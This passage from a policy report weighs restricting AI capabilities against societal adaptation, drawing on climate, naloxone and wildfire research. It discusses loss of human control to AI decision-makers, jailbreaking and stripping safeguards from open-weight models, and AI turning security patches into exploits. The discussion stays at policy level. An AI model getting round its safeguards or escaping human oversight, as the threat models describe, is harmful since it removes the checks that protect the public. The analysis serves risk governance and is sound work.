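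The studies disagree about deaths partly because they cover different laws. Doleac and Mukherjee argue that their monthly local data are more precise, and point out that most states passed their laws in 2014 or later, when Rees and colleagues' data were ending. In the version of their paper published in 2019, Rees and colleagues report that the fall in deaths appeared to come from states that passed laws before 2011.

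*Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone* (Peet, Powell and Pacula, 2024) offers a more convincing explanation. Until February 2016, pharmacies sold naloxone only for injection, which took some training. Then Narcan, a nasal spray that anyone can use, came on the market. Before the spray, laws that let pharmacists supply naloxone directly added only 1.41 pharmacy claims per 100,000 residents and had no detectable effect on deaths. After it arrived, the same states had 9.20 additional claims per 100,000, and deaths from opioids other than synthetic ones like fentanyl fell significantly.

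If so, Doleac and Mukherjee were right that the laws of those years saved few lives, but probably wrong about why. Pharmacies were handing out little more naloxone than before, so it is hard to see how naloxone could have caused a large increase in drug use. Pharmacy records leave out the naloxone that community groups gave away. One programme in Baltimore went from giving out about 500 kits a year to more than 9,000 in 2016, but most of that increase came after Doleac and Mukherjee's data ended.

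Doleac and Mukherjee's evidence that naloxone leads to riskier drug use also looks weaker than it did. Alexeev (2026), in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, reports that they used incorrect dates for some laws, invalid statistical tests and Google search data whose origin nobody can verify. After correcting these problems, Alexeev found no increase in opioid emergency admissions. Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone "Moral Hazard" Paper* adds that 15 states lacked hospital data for some quarters and that Alexeev couldn't reproduce the figures for theft. Filter favours harm reduction, but the criticisms are specific enough for others to check. Doleac and Mukherjee's published version (2022) had kept the findings on emergency visits and theft, but also said that naloxone has "a clear and important role in harm reduction". On present evidence, any moral hazard from naloxone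 is too small to justify withholding it.

### Does learning about adaptation reduce support for emission cuts?

*Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship* (Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash, 2018) sets out two rival predictions about public opinion. Hearing about adaptation could reduce support for cutting emissions by making climate change seem manageable, or increase it by making the danger seem closer and more real.

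In 2015, Carrico and colleagues tested whether talking about adaptation raises or lowers concern about climate change. They showed people one of three versions of a news article, which described an irrigation technology as a way to improve efficiency, reduce emissions or protect farms from drought. Political moderates who read the drought version rated climate change as a higher priority than those who read the others. A second experiment didn't reproduce this result, so the study is weak evidence that talking about adaptation helps, but neither experiment gave any sign that it does harm. Urban, Vačkářová and Badura (2020), in *Climate Adaptation and Climate Mitigation Do Not Undermine Each Other*, ran five more experiments with 4,800 people in four countries and found no evidence that adaptation policy reduces support for mitigation, or the reverse.

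Farmers' views matter here because they would have to do much of the work of cutting farm emissions. In *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025) showed some of 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato growers a 90-second video about cover crops, which protect the soil and store carbon. The adaptation version presented the crops as a way to make the farm more resilient, and the emissions version presented them as a way to reduce emissions. Support for a national plan to cut farm emissions was 54% among those who saw no video, 66% after the emissions video and 75% after the adaptation video. Only the adaptation video had a clearly significant effect, of about half a point on a seven-point scale, and it didn't change the minds of farmers who strongly opposed the plan.

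Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel (2024), in *Balancing climate change mitigation and national adaptation*, reached a less comforting conclusion from an experiment with 2,182 Germans. They argue that emphasising damage close to home may push people to favour adaptation over mitigation. They measured how people balanced the two, whereas most of the other experiments asked about support for mitigation alone. Both results can be true, because someone who has just read about local floods may want more mitigation and more adaptation, but still choose to fund flood defences first.

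Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet ought to be more likely than adaptation to weaken support for cutting emissions, because it could cancel some of the warming instead of helping people live with it. But Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, found no average fall in that support after people read balanced information about the technology. In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, groups played a game in which they spent money to avoid a shared disaster, and having a technical fallback did not make them spend less on prevention.

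### From opinions to budgets

These experiments are fairly good evidence that ordinary people don't treat adaptation as an excuse, but much weaker evidence about what governments do. Most recorded what people said within minutes of reading an article or watching a video. In the Norwegian study, 49% of the farmers said they intended to apply for a cover crop subsidy that year, but when Byfuglien and colleagues checked the official records, only 16% had. The videos made no difference to who applied.

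A government also has to divide a limited budget, and voters may accept adaptation more readily than mitigation. Sanford, Mlakar and colleagues (2026), in *Public support for climate mitigation and adaptation policies across Europe*, surveyed 27,910 people in nine countries and found that respondents supported both aims but slightly preferred specific adaptation measures. Support for adaptation depended mainly on whether people thought it would work, while support for mitigation depended more on its visible costs and on party politics. A government seeking a popular climate policy could reasonably conclude that sea walls are politically safer than fuel taxes, even if no voter had turned against emission cuts.

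Nobody can randomly assign some governments to adapt and others not to, and comparisons between countries are unreliable because wealth and exposure to disasters affect both adaptation and mitigation. History allows only a rough check. Global emissions kept rising while many campaigners treated adaptation as taboo, and the growth slowed only after adaptation had become respectable. Cheap solar power and slower growth in China probably explain much more of that slowdown than adaptation does, but there is no sign that avoiding the subject of adaptation led to more mitigation. Aid budgets also don't support Sutoris's claim that adaptation has taken "center stage", since rich countries still give more for cutting emissions.

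The sea wall example is still the best reason for concern. It depends on how a government calculates its own interest, which no survey of the public has tested. People do respond to protection when their own money is at stake. For example, they build houses behind new levees. I therefore think who bears the remaining loss matters more than whether talk of adaptation makes the public complacent.

### When protection creates a new danger

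Adaptation can also do harm without making anybody careless. Maladaptation is a protective measure that increases someone else's risk, or one's own risk later. For example, a sea wall can cut off the supply of sand to the next beach, and air conditioners blow waste heat into the street.

The coast of south-western Bangladesh is a well-documented case. From the 1960s, the government enclosed low islands in the delta with earth embankments to keep salt water off the fields. For decades this worked, and people grew more rice. But the embankments also kept out the silt that the tides had been bringing, which had built the land up as the soil settled. A 2015 study by Auerbach and colleagues found that land inside the embankments was 1 to 1.5 metres lower than the neighbouring mangrove forest, which the tides still reached. They attributed this mainly to the missing silt, along with faster compaction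 of the soil, the removal of the forest and higher tides.

In 2009 Cyclone Aila broke through several embankments. Because the fields now lay so low, the tide flooded some of them twice a day for up to two years, until crews closed the gaps. The water also left tens of centimetres of silt, as much as decades of normal tides would have brought. In parts of the delta, people now open embankments deliberately to let silt raise the land, one basin at a time. Farmers in the flooded basin lose several seasons of crops, so the practice works only if someone compensates them.

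Millions of people have lived and farmed behind the embankments, so building them wasn't obviously a mistake. But a calculation that covered only the first twenty years would have missed most of the cost.

### Making those who cause the danger pay

If the rich country in the example had to compensate the atoll for its losses, it would start cutting emissions again. With the walls already built, the cuts would cost it 25 but save it 10 at home and 30 in compensation. It would then choose both walls and cuts, the cheapest outcome for the two places combined.

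For this to work, the payment has to rise with emissions. If the rich country sent the atoll a fixed 30 every year, the islanders would be better off, but the rich country would have no more reason to cut emissions. Real schemes often lack this link. Vermont and New York passed laws in 2024 to make fossil fuel companies help pay for adaptation, and both states have had to defend them in court. The charges depend on past emissions, so a company can't reduce what it owes by selling less oil now, though it might worry about similar laws in the future. The Adaptation Fund under the Kyoto Protocol got money from a 2% share of the credits issued for projects that cut emissions in developing countries, which amounted to a charge on mitigation.

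A tax on each tonne of carbon dioxide, with the revenue going to adaptation, would fit the theory better. But the revenue would shrink as emissions fall, while the sea would keep rising for centuries, so a government would need to save some of the money. A country can also tax only its own polluters, so an atoll with hardly any would raise almost nothing. The same principle lies behind calls for AI developers to fund society's preparations for AI, and there too the question is whether a company would pay less for causing less danger.

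Insurers deal with a smaller version of the problem by making customers bear part of each loss and charging less to those who take precautions. Florida requires home insurers to offer discounts for features such as stronger roof attachments and protected windows. Higher premiums make these discounts worth more, but they also leave some households unable to afford the improvements.

Protecting people from a harm can also lead them towards preventing it. Doleac and Mukherjee found that naloxone laws had worse effects on deaths in places with fewer drug treatment facilities. Peet and colleagues found that once naloxone nasal spray was available, more people entered treatment in states where pharmacists could supply it directly. Someone who has just survived an overdose may be unusually willing to accept treatment, but can get it only if a clinic has room.

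## How has the distinction been applied to AI, and does the comparison hold?

An early argument for "AI adaptation" concerned people in much the same position as the islanders on the atoll. Even if well-meaning developers build AI that is powerful enough to transform the world economy and does what they intend, its benefits could take years to reach most of the world. In the meantime, the disruption could hurt hundreds of millions of people, mainly in countries that had no part in building the technology and have little to protect them. The arrival of such AI was a deliberate assumption, like the warming assumed in planning a sea wall, and the conclusion was that preparing for the upheaval would take research and money.

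How much preparation can achieve depends on how fast the change comes. If AI took fifty years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them, governments would have time to expand training and welfare. If it took three years, probably no safety net would be enough, and a plan for adapting would have to include slowing the rollout.

Research on the misuse of AI led to a similar distinction. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a "Misuse Chain", in which someone acquires a capability and uses it to cause harm, and society then responds. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which Anderljung co-wrote, gives the fullest version of the distinction and extends the chain to accidents and loss of control over AI. It compares capability-modifying interventions, which change what AI capabilities are developed or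 who can get them, to cutting emissions. It uses "adaptation" to mean reducing the harm expected from a given capability that has spread to a given extent.

### From development to impact

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps. A developer creates a capability (development), people gain access to it (diffusion), and someone uses it in a way that could cause harm (use). That use may cause harm (initial harm), which may have wider consequences (impact). The use can be malicious or careless, and there may be no user in some cases where people lose control of an AI.

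Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends personalised emails to trick people into giving away passwords or secrets. A company develops a general-purpose model that can write such emails, and makes it widely available. A criminal uses it to write to employees of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm comes when one of them is fooled and the criminal gets into the company's files. The criminal sells the files to a foreign government, which copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it, and people die as a result.

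Capability-modifying interventions act on the first two steps. At the development step, the company could train its model to refuse such requests, or make its output easier to identify as AI-generated. At the diffusion step, it could release the model in stages, or keep it on its own servers so that it can cut off customers who break the rules.

Adaptation acts on the other three:

- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use less likely. The manufacturer could make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and governments could make phishing riskier by prosecuting it. Punishment comes after the crime, but it belongs here because the threat of it discourages people from trying.
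- **Defence** assumes that the criminal sends the emails and makes them less likely to work. The manufacturer could train its staff, install software that warns of suspicious messages, and let only a few people open sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.
- **Remedy** assumes that the theft succeeds and limits what follows. The manufacturer could keep some false documents among the real ones. Governments could make it less attractive for employees to work for the foreign buyer, since stolen plans are often hard to use without their know-how.

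*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language version of the argument, suggests more familiar measures for an ordinary financial scam: spam filters as a defence, and insurance or compensation as a remedy.

Each kind of adaptation lowers one factor in the expected loss:

expected loss = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

As an invented example, suppose criminals make 1,000 email attacks a year, each with a 2% chance of success, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected annual loss is $20 million. If adaptation halves all three factors, the loss falls to $2.5 million. But if AI makes the emails so cheap to send that criminals send ten times as many, the same measures leave a loss of $25 million, more than the original $20 million. Adaptation can therefore work as intended while total losses still rise.

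Bernardi and colleagues apply the same steps to three larger dangers.

| | Election manipulation | Attacks on infrastructure | Loss of control to AI decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Someone makes fake media about candidates or voting | AI helps a terrorist group attack computer systems that run essential services | Institutions hand more and more decisions to AI |
| Initial harm | Voters believe false things | Services go offline or equipment breaks | AI makes high-stakes decisions without effective human oversight |
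| Impact | The result doesn't reflect what voters want | Deaths, economic damage, risk of war | Bad decisions and, at worst, permanent loss of human control |
| Avoidance | Criminalise interference; make account holders prove they are human | Cooperate across borders to catch and prosecute attackers | Limit automation of high-stakes decisions |
| Defence | Public awareness campaigns; records of where media came from | Use AI to find and fix flaws; share information about attacks | Human approval, audits, whistleblower protection, alignment research |
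| Remedy | Open investigations and, in extreme cases, a new election | Backup power, rapid repair, compensation | Remove harmful AI decision-makers; share incident reports |

Bernardi and colleagues offer these examples to help people think of measures, and make no claim about how well any of them would work. Some look much weaker than others. A hospital with a generator can treat patients through a power cut, whoever caused it. But people can remove an AI system from a position of power only if they still have the authority and the means to do it, which the loss of control puts in doubt.

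### Why restricting capabilities isn't enough

Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons for not relying on capability modification alone. One is that the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. The computing needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million. Two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A government that wanted to control everything above a fixed level of ability would have to supervise smaller and smaller developers, and eventually perhaps individuals. Bernardi and colleagues consider this impractical and undesirable. Rules that apply only to the most advanced models of the day may remain workable, but they would stop covering a dangerous capability once less advanced models had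 it.

Safeguards also fail. Some developers leave them out, as the French company Mistral did with some of its models so that users could "test and refine moderation" themselves. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can often remove its safeguards cheaply. People without a copy can sometimes get round them with carefully written prompts. Models can also leak online, as Meta's Llama did a week after the company offered it to researchers on request.

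Finally, restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. Removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder a bioterrorist, but it would also hinder students and people trying to cure diseases. The developer often can't tell good uses from bad, because a question about how to break into a network could come from a thief or from someone whose job is to secure it. Measures further along the chain can take more of the circumstances into account, so Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer them.

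They also propose a rough test of whether a restriction is worth having, based on the product of two ratios. The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is the share of misuse the restriction prevents divided by the share of legitimate use it prevents. If the product is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm, leaving aside the cost of running it.

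Suppose a model receives one malicious request for every 1,000 legitimate ones, and the malicious request does 100 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good. The value ratio is 100/1,000, or 0.1. A filter that blocks 80% of malicious requests and 2% of legitimate ones has a targetedness ratio of 80/2, or 40. The product of the two ratios is 4, so the harm the filter prevents is four times the benefit it blocks.

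If nine out of ten of the blocked criminals get the same help from a model without a filter, while the blocked legitimate users give up, the filter prevents only 8% of the misuse. The product then falls to 0.4, and society would be better off without the filter. As with OxyContin, the result depends on what people can switch to. If the legitimate users switch as readily as the criminals, the ratio stays at 4, but the filter makes little difference to anyone.

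Anderljung and Hazell still favour restriction where later measures are too weak, where the potential harm is very large, or where it can be done with little effect on legitimate use. Nuclear weapons meet the first two conditions. There is no good defence against them, so governments try to limit who can get them. Bernardi and colleagues likewise say their main worry is that readers will take their paper as a call for less capability modification.

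### The adaptation cycle

Society can't prepare once and then stop, because capabilities keep changing. Bernardi and colleagues therefore describe adaptation as a repeating cycle:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks that advanced AI creates or makes worse.
2. Identify possible responses and assess them.
3. Put the best ones in place, measure how well they work, and start again.

Information for the first step can come from several points in an AI system's life. Records of who is using large amounts of computing power suggest where new capabilities will appear. Tests before release show what a model can do, usage data show where people rely on it, and incident reports show what has gone wrong. Earlier information leaves more time to act. Two US government research agencies, for example, funded work on protecting infrastructure because they expected AI that could find software flaws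 to become widely available.

The second step sometimes requires an invention, such as the air bag for cars. The third is often the slowest. Serious measures against smoking came decades after the harm was discovered. People may not agree that there is a problem, the responsible institutions may lack money or expertise, and countries may fail to coordinate.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to carry out this cycle. That is narrower than the meaning this report has used so far, which also covers withstanding a shock and recovering from it. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) try to measure the broader kind. They sort indicators into vulnerability (such as poor public health), coping capacity (such as stockpiles of medicines) and adaptive capacity (such as training for future cybersecurity staff). They tried the method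 on Australia and found several gaps, including in its stockpiles. But nobody has established how much resilience is enough, so they could not say whether Australia had it, and a society could repeat the cycle for years without knowing whether it was keeping up.

### What counts as adaptation?

A law against phishing changes the behaviour of people who would otherwise cause the danger, not what is exposed to it, which looks more like acting at the source. Bernardi and colleagues can call it adaptation because they treat the AI capability as the source, and the law doesn't change that capability. They also count speed limits among the ways society adapted to cars, though someone who treats the crash as the danger would call a speed limit mitigation.

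The boundary has also moved. In 2023 Anderljung and Hazell counted limits on the other things a criminal needs, such as chemicals or realistic social media accounts, as interventions on capabilities. In the 2024 framework, limiting access to key resources is avoidance, which is a form of adaptation. A rule requiring chemical suppliers to check their customers would therefore be a capability intervention under the 2023 classification and adaptation under the 2024 one.

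Avoidance has many of the weaknesses of restriction. It has to cover everyone who might misuse the technology, and it can block legitimate activity. Requiring social media users to prove that they are human hinders bots, but also dissidents who need to stay anonymous. Limits on automated decisions would also prevent some good decisions. The programme for adapting to AI includes bans, though the word "adaptation" will probably make readers think of spam filters and backup generators. Evidence on drug enforcement is a better guide to how these bans will work than evidence on cyclone shelters.

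The treatment of alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want, is harder to justify. Bernardi and colleagues list training methods that produce safer outputs as capability modification. Yet their defences against loss of control include investing in making sure that AI systems act "in accordance with our wishes", even where people can't supervise them effectively. They count this as a defence because the initial harm in that example is AI making important decisions without effective oversight. Better tools for checking an AI system's work would prevent that harm even if institutions used AI just as much.

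That covers methods of supervision, but not changing what the AI system is trying to do. If the danger is an AI system with the wrong goals, giving it better ones acts directly on the source. Excluding goals because they aren't capabilities would also mean that training a model to refuse harmful requests isn't capability modification. It is clearer to count alignment as mitigation and oversight as adaptation. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) makes roughly this distinction, treating resilience as an alternative both to slowing AI development and to solving alignment. Resilience there means keeping it physically and institutionally possible to contain an AI system, and ensuring that society could survive the emergency shutdowns that containment might require.

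If alignment counts as mitigation rather than adaptation, the remaining adaptations to loss of control look weak, because human approval, audits and whistleblowers help much less once people are no longer in charge.

Another objection is that taking the spread of AI as given, which is meant as a way of organising measures, can become a prediction that nobody can stop it. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, warn that "societal resilience" could become a buzzword. They note that technology companies already use the term in promotional material and in arguments against regulation. The term can suggest that the technology is inevitable and that everyone else must adjust. They propose assessing what companies do for resilience. A company that sells AI agents (systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a browser or an email account)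 affects how well everyone else can adapt when it decides how much the agents do without asking and whether customers can see when something has gone wrong.

### Comparing AI with climate change, fire and drugs

Earlier disputes over climate, fire and drugs are useful precedents only where AI resembles them in the relevant way.

| | Climate change | Wildfire | Illegal opioids | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
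| How quickly does the danger grow? | Over decades or longer | Fuel over decades, a fire within hours | Over a few years | Over months or years |
| How many sources are there? | Billions of emitters | Lightning and anyone with a match | Many dealers and producers | A few leading developers, many more behind them |
| Does the danger respond to defences? | No | No | Yes, suppliers switch products | Yes, attackers do, and AI systems might |
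| Is it easy to trace harm to its cause? | Fairly | Often | Often | Often not |
| Can people undo what has happened at the source? | Only by removing the gas | They can clear fuel | They can disrupt supply, but it often returns | Not once copies are public |
| Can the source help with defence? | Very little | Yes, through deliberate burning | Partly, through methadone | Yes, especially in software |

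Adaptation is harder when risks arrive quickly. According to an article in Resources, a magazine about environmental economics, the greatest climate risks are decades or centuries away, while some AI experts fear catastrophe within several years. The successes that advocates of adaptation cite came slowly. Road deaths, for example, began to fall only around 1970, long after cars had become common.

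One of the main arguments for adapting to climate change is that emission cuts take decades to have much effect. That argument also doesn't apply to AI, because a company that decides against releasing a dangerous model avoids the danger at once. But the benefit may not last as long as that of emission cuts, because the next developer may be able to build an equivalent model for much less money.

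**The number of sources** currently favours mitigation. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has worked mostly on climate change, contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of leading AI companies and a dozen or two states that matter. On this measure AI looks more like CFCs than carbon dioxide. Large training runs also need a lot of specialised computing hardware, which governments can detect and count. But Simons and colleagues point out that turning an existing model into an agent takes no such training run, so far more companies can do it. And once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can download and alter it, and so become a source.

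The CFC phase-out also depended on substitutes that were harmless enough. The climate essay argues that it is harder to win support for restraint on AI because nobody claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. That understates the benefits of fossil fuels, which heated homes and powered industry for two centuries. The more important difference is that solar panels can now do much of what coal did without emitting carbon dioxide, while many AI capabilities have no such substitute. Finding a flaw in software, for example, is the same task whether one means to repair it or exploit it.

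**Intelligent adversaries** make protection less effective over time. A cyclone shelter built forty years ago still works if somebody maintains it, but a phisher who learns how a spam filter works will write emails that get past it. Attackers also look for the easiest target, so one company's defences can send them to another company, much as a sea wall can move erosion along the coast. Restrictions also become less effective, since people look for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell note that many safeguards work best when few people know the details. In one respect, though, human adversaries are easier to deal with than the weather, because governments can deter criminals by threatening punishment.

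Deterrence requires **traceability**, because it depends on catching the right person. Bernardi and colleagues think that AI's role in causing harm is often far more indirect, diffuse and unpredictable than that of carbon dioxide or cigarettes. If so, the first and third steps of their cycle become harder, because it is difficult to prepare for a harm nobody has noticed, or to tell whether a response has reduced it. The naloxone studies show how long such questions can stay open even when the harm is deaths, which are easy to count. It would also be harder to make developers pay for the damage they cause.

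Poor traceability is just as much of a problem for restriction, since a regulator has to know which capability to restrict. It is a reason to prefer general resilience to plans for particular threats. Simons and colleagues argue that resilience suits such problems because people don't have to list every possible failure in advance. Poor traceability is also a reason to mark AI output so that others can recognise it. Anderljung and Hazell favour such measures because they hardly affect legitimate use and make later interventions more effective.

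Reversibility depends on how a developer releases a model. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Publishing a model for download is like burning coal, in that it can be held back beforehand but some of the harm can't be avoided afterwards. That strengthens the case for restriction before publication and for adaptation after it. The comparison isn't exact, because a given amount of carbon dioxide goes on causing roughly the same warming, while the danger from a published model may change. It may fall as people fix the weaknesses the model can exploit, or rise as people build better tools around it. Some social effects may also be hard to reverse even if the technology isn't. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of mass unemployment that leads to political instability, which would be harder to deal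 with than the early stages of automation.

Suppressing wildfires can let dead wood build up and make later fires worse. Withholding AI can have a similar effect, although the buildup depends on companies continuing to improve their models in private. If they then release a much more capable model, society faces a large change with no practice on smaller ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports dealing with present AI harms for the related reason that doing so builds knowledge before greater risks arrive. The value of practice is a reason to release capabilities gradually when the early harms are small, but not when a capability's first misuse could be a catastrophe.

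**The benefits of adaptation** are also spread more widely for AI than for climate. A repair to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, whereas a flood barrier protects the town that pays for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as Simons and colleagues summarise it, argues that individual organisations will invest too little in resilience because its benefits are so widely spread. Self-interest, which partly drives climate adaptation, will therefore produce less of the adaptation that AI requires.

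The strongest argument for adaptation is that AI can supply some of the defence. Foresters similarly light small fires to prevent large ones, but the advantage is much greater with AI. A model that finds flaws in software can find them for the people who maintain it. Anderljung and Hazell observe that if flawless code is possible, defenders who keep repairing their systems could eventually become invulnerable to attacks that exploit such flaws. Restricting the capability too broadly could therefore leave defenders worse off.

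Whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, known as the offence-defence balance, varies from one field to another. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes this balance as hard to judge even in cybersecurity, and the prospects for defenders are worse with chemical weapons. In a 2021 experiment that Anderljung and Hazell describe, researchers reversed the settings of a drug-discovery program and within hours had a list of more than 40,000 toxic molecules, but the program can't protect a city from them. Anderljung and Hazell think limiting the harm from such an attack would be difficult, and put more weight on controlling the materials and screening orders for chemicals.

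Even in software, defenders benefit most if they get the capability first. Bernardi and colleagues hope defenders can use the most advanced models to fix flaws before attackers get models good enough to find them, so they recommend releasing models in stages, which is a restriction on diffusion. Mitigation and adaptation are substitutes in most economic models of climate policy, but here they can be complements, because a delay and the ability to repair software quickly each make the other more valuable. If nobody makes the repairs, the restriction only postpones the attacks.

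## Can dangerous AI capabilities be kept from spreading?

Giving defenders a new capability first is useful only if attackers have to wait for it. People who want to restrict dangerous AI and people who put more faith in preparation disagree mainly about how long governments and companies can make attackers wait, and with what drawbacks. Those who favour lasting restriction call their policy nonproliferation, after the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

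*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes one of the clearest cases for keeping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They want to keep AI that could help build weapons away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, despite its limited expertise, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000. A similar group with an AI model as good as an expert virologist might start a pandemic. Superpowers can deter each other with threats, but terrorists are less predictable, so Hendrycks and colleagues would limit what terrorists can do.

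The proposed policy has three parts. The first is compute security, or treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip could also estimate its location from how long signals take to reach known landmarks, and shut down if smuggled abroad.

The second pillar, information security, is meant to protect the weights of dangerous models and the research behind them from well-resourced terrorists and disloyal employees, but not from a superpower's spies. Keeping those spies out would mean losing many of the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about companies publishing weights, because nobody can take them back. They suggest an international ban on publishing any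 model with the skills of an expert virologist.

Safeguards, the third pillar, cover models that the public can use. Developers would train these models to refuse dangerous requests and would filter their inputs and outputs. They would also check customers' identities, so that a virologist could get help that an anonymous user could not. Governments would test these safeguards. If a model helped someone cause a catastrophe, the law would presume its developer partly responsible.

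In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson reaches a similar conclusion from a more sceptical starting point. He admires *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity and cars did. Thompson agrees that the economic evidence so far looks normal, but thinks the dangers may not be. He writes that cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses", whereas AI may soon design its own successors. He says an abnormal technology would compel "extraordinary regulations that prevent private companies from selling their products and services", a passage Kapoor and Narayanan quote in their 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

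Thompson's best argument is that new abilities can surprise even the developers, and nobody can have a defence ready for a danger they did not foresee. Recent test results give this some support. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two models tested in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing in 2023.

### Attackers, defenders and slow repairs

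Hendrycks and colleagues would use the offence-defence balance to decide which technologies to restrict. They argue that a technology should spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and that governments should restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. If it favours attackers but the harm would stay local, they consider restriction debatable.

They put both engineered viruses and attacks on critical infrastructure in the restricted group. A virus keeps multiplying while researchers look for a treatment. Defenders of infrastructure have to repair every flaw, because an attacker needs only one, but known flaws can go unrepaired for years or decades, a problem called "patch lag". A water plant may be unable to stop its systems for an update, or the company that wrote the software may have closed.

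Kapoor and Narayanan use a different example from computing history, the automatic tools called fuzzers, which programmers have had for years and which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. They find flaws at a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. Fuzzers became standard defensive tools, partly because defenders know their own systems better than outsiders do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be rough. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites and search engines.

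Both histories are accurate, because the balance depends on the defender as well as the capability. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Chrome, which Google updates constantly, has little patch lag. The same flaw-finding model could therefore make Chrome safer and a water plant less safe. Even well-maintained software is more vulnerable after a fix is published until it reaches users' computers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that an open-weight model could use Firefox fixes to work out how to attack people who hadn't received them yet, for about $1,000 of computing.

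The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a dispute about whether defences can keep up with attacks. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that fast. Delangue's point holds for organisations that can install the defence quickly, but Papadatos is right that many can't, including those where an attack is most likely to kill people.

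### Why restriction gets harder every year

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts that AI could help terrorists and that society isn't ready. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she thinks restricting access indefinitely would fail. Her argument depends on what a policy is trying to control.

A frontier target is whatever the most capable models are at a given time. These models cost more to train each year, so only a few companies can build them, and governments can watch those companies. A fixed-capability target is a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid. The cost of reaching that level falls once someone has done it, because researchers find training methods that need less computing, chips improve, and later developers can copy what worked. Terrorism is a fixed-capability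 problem because a terrorist who can make smallpox with last year's model doesn't need a newer one.

Suppose the first model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million to train, and the cost then falls by two-thirds a year. After three years it is $3.7 million, and after five about $400,000. A regulator would then have to supervise ever smaller developers, as Bernardi and colleagues warned. Real costs can fall this fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2025 that frontier performance reaches home computers within a year (*Open-weight models*).

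Using a model gets cheaper as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the advertised prices of two models that did about equally well on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. Tracking large shipments of chips does not stop someone from running tasks at that price.

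Toner illustrates this with an imagined world in which building a small nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. At first, governments could track large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive every year while preventing less. Real nuclear technology never developed this way, which is one reason nonproliferation has worked as well as it has.

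Toner thinks chip controls are useless for stopping someone from putting eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can assemble the hundreds of thousands that a frontier model may require. Those chips are still highly concentrated, with 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 going to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But the controls depend on continued political support. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would license exports of Nvidia's H200 and other advanced chips. Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts", while Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defends it.

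Some people reply to Toner that the frontier is the right focus even when the concern is terrorism, because whoever has the best model can defend against anyone with an older one. She agrees that this will sometimes work. But it depends on defenders using the better model, and a hospital that takes two years to replace its software gains little from a model released last week.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

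The usual measure of how quickly capabilities spread is how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers.

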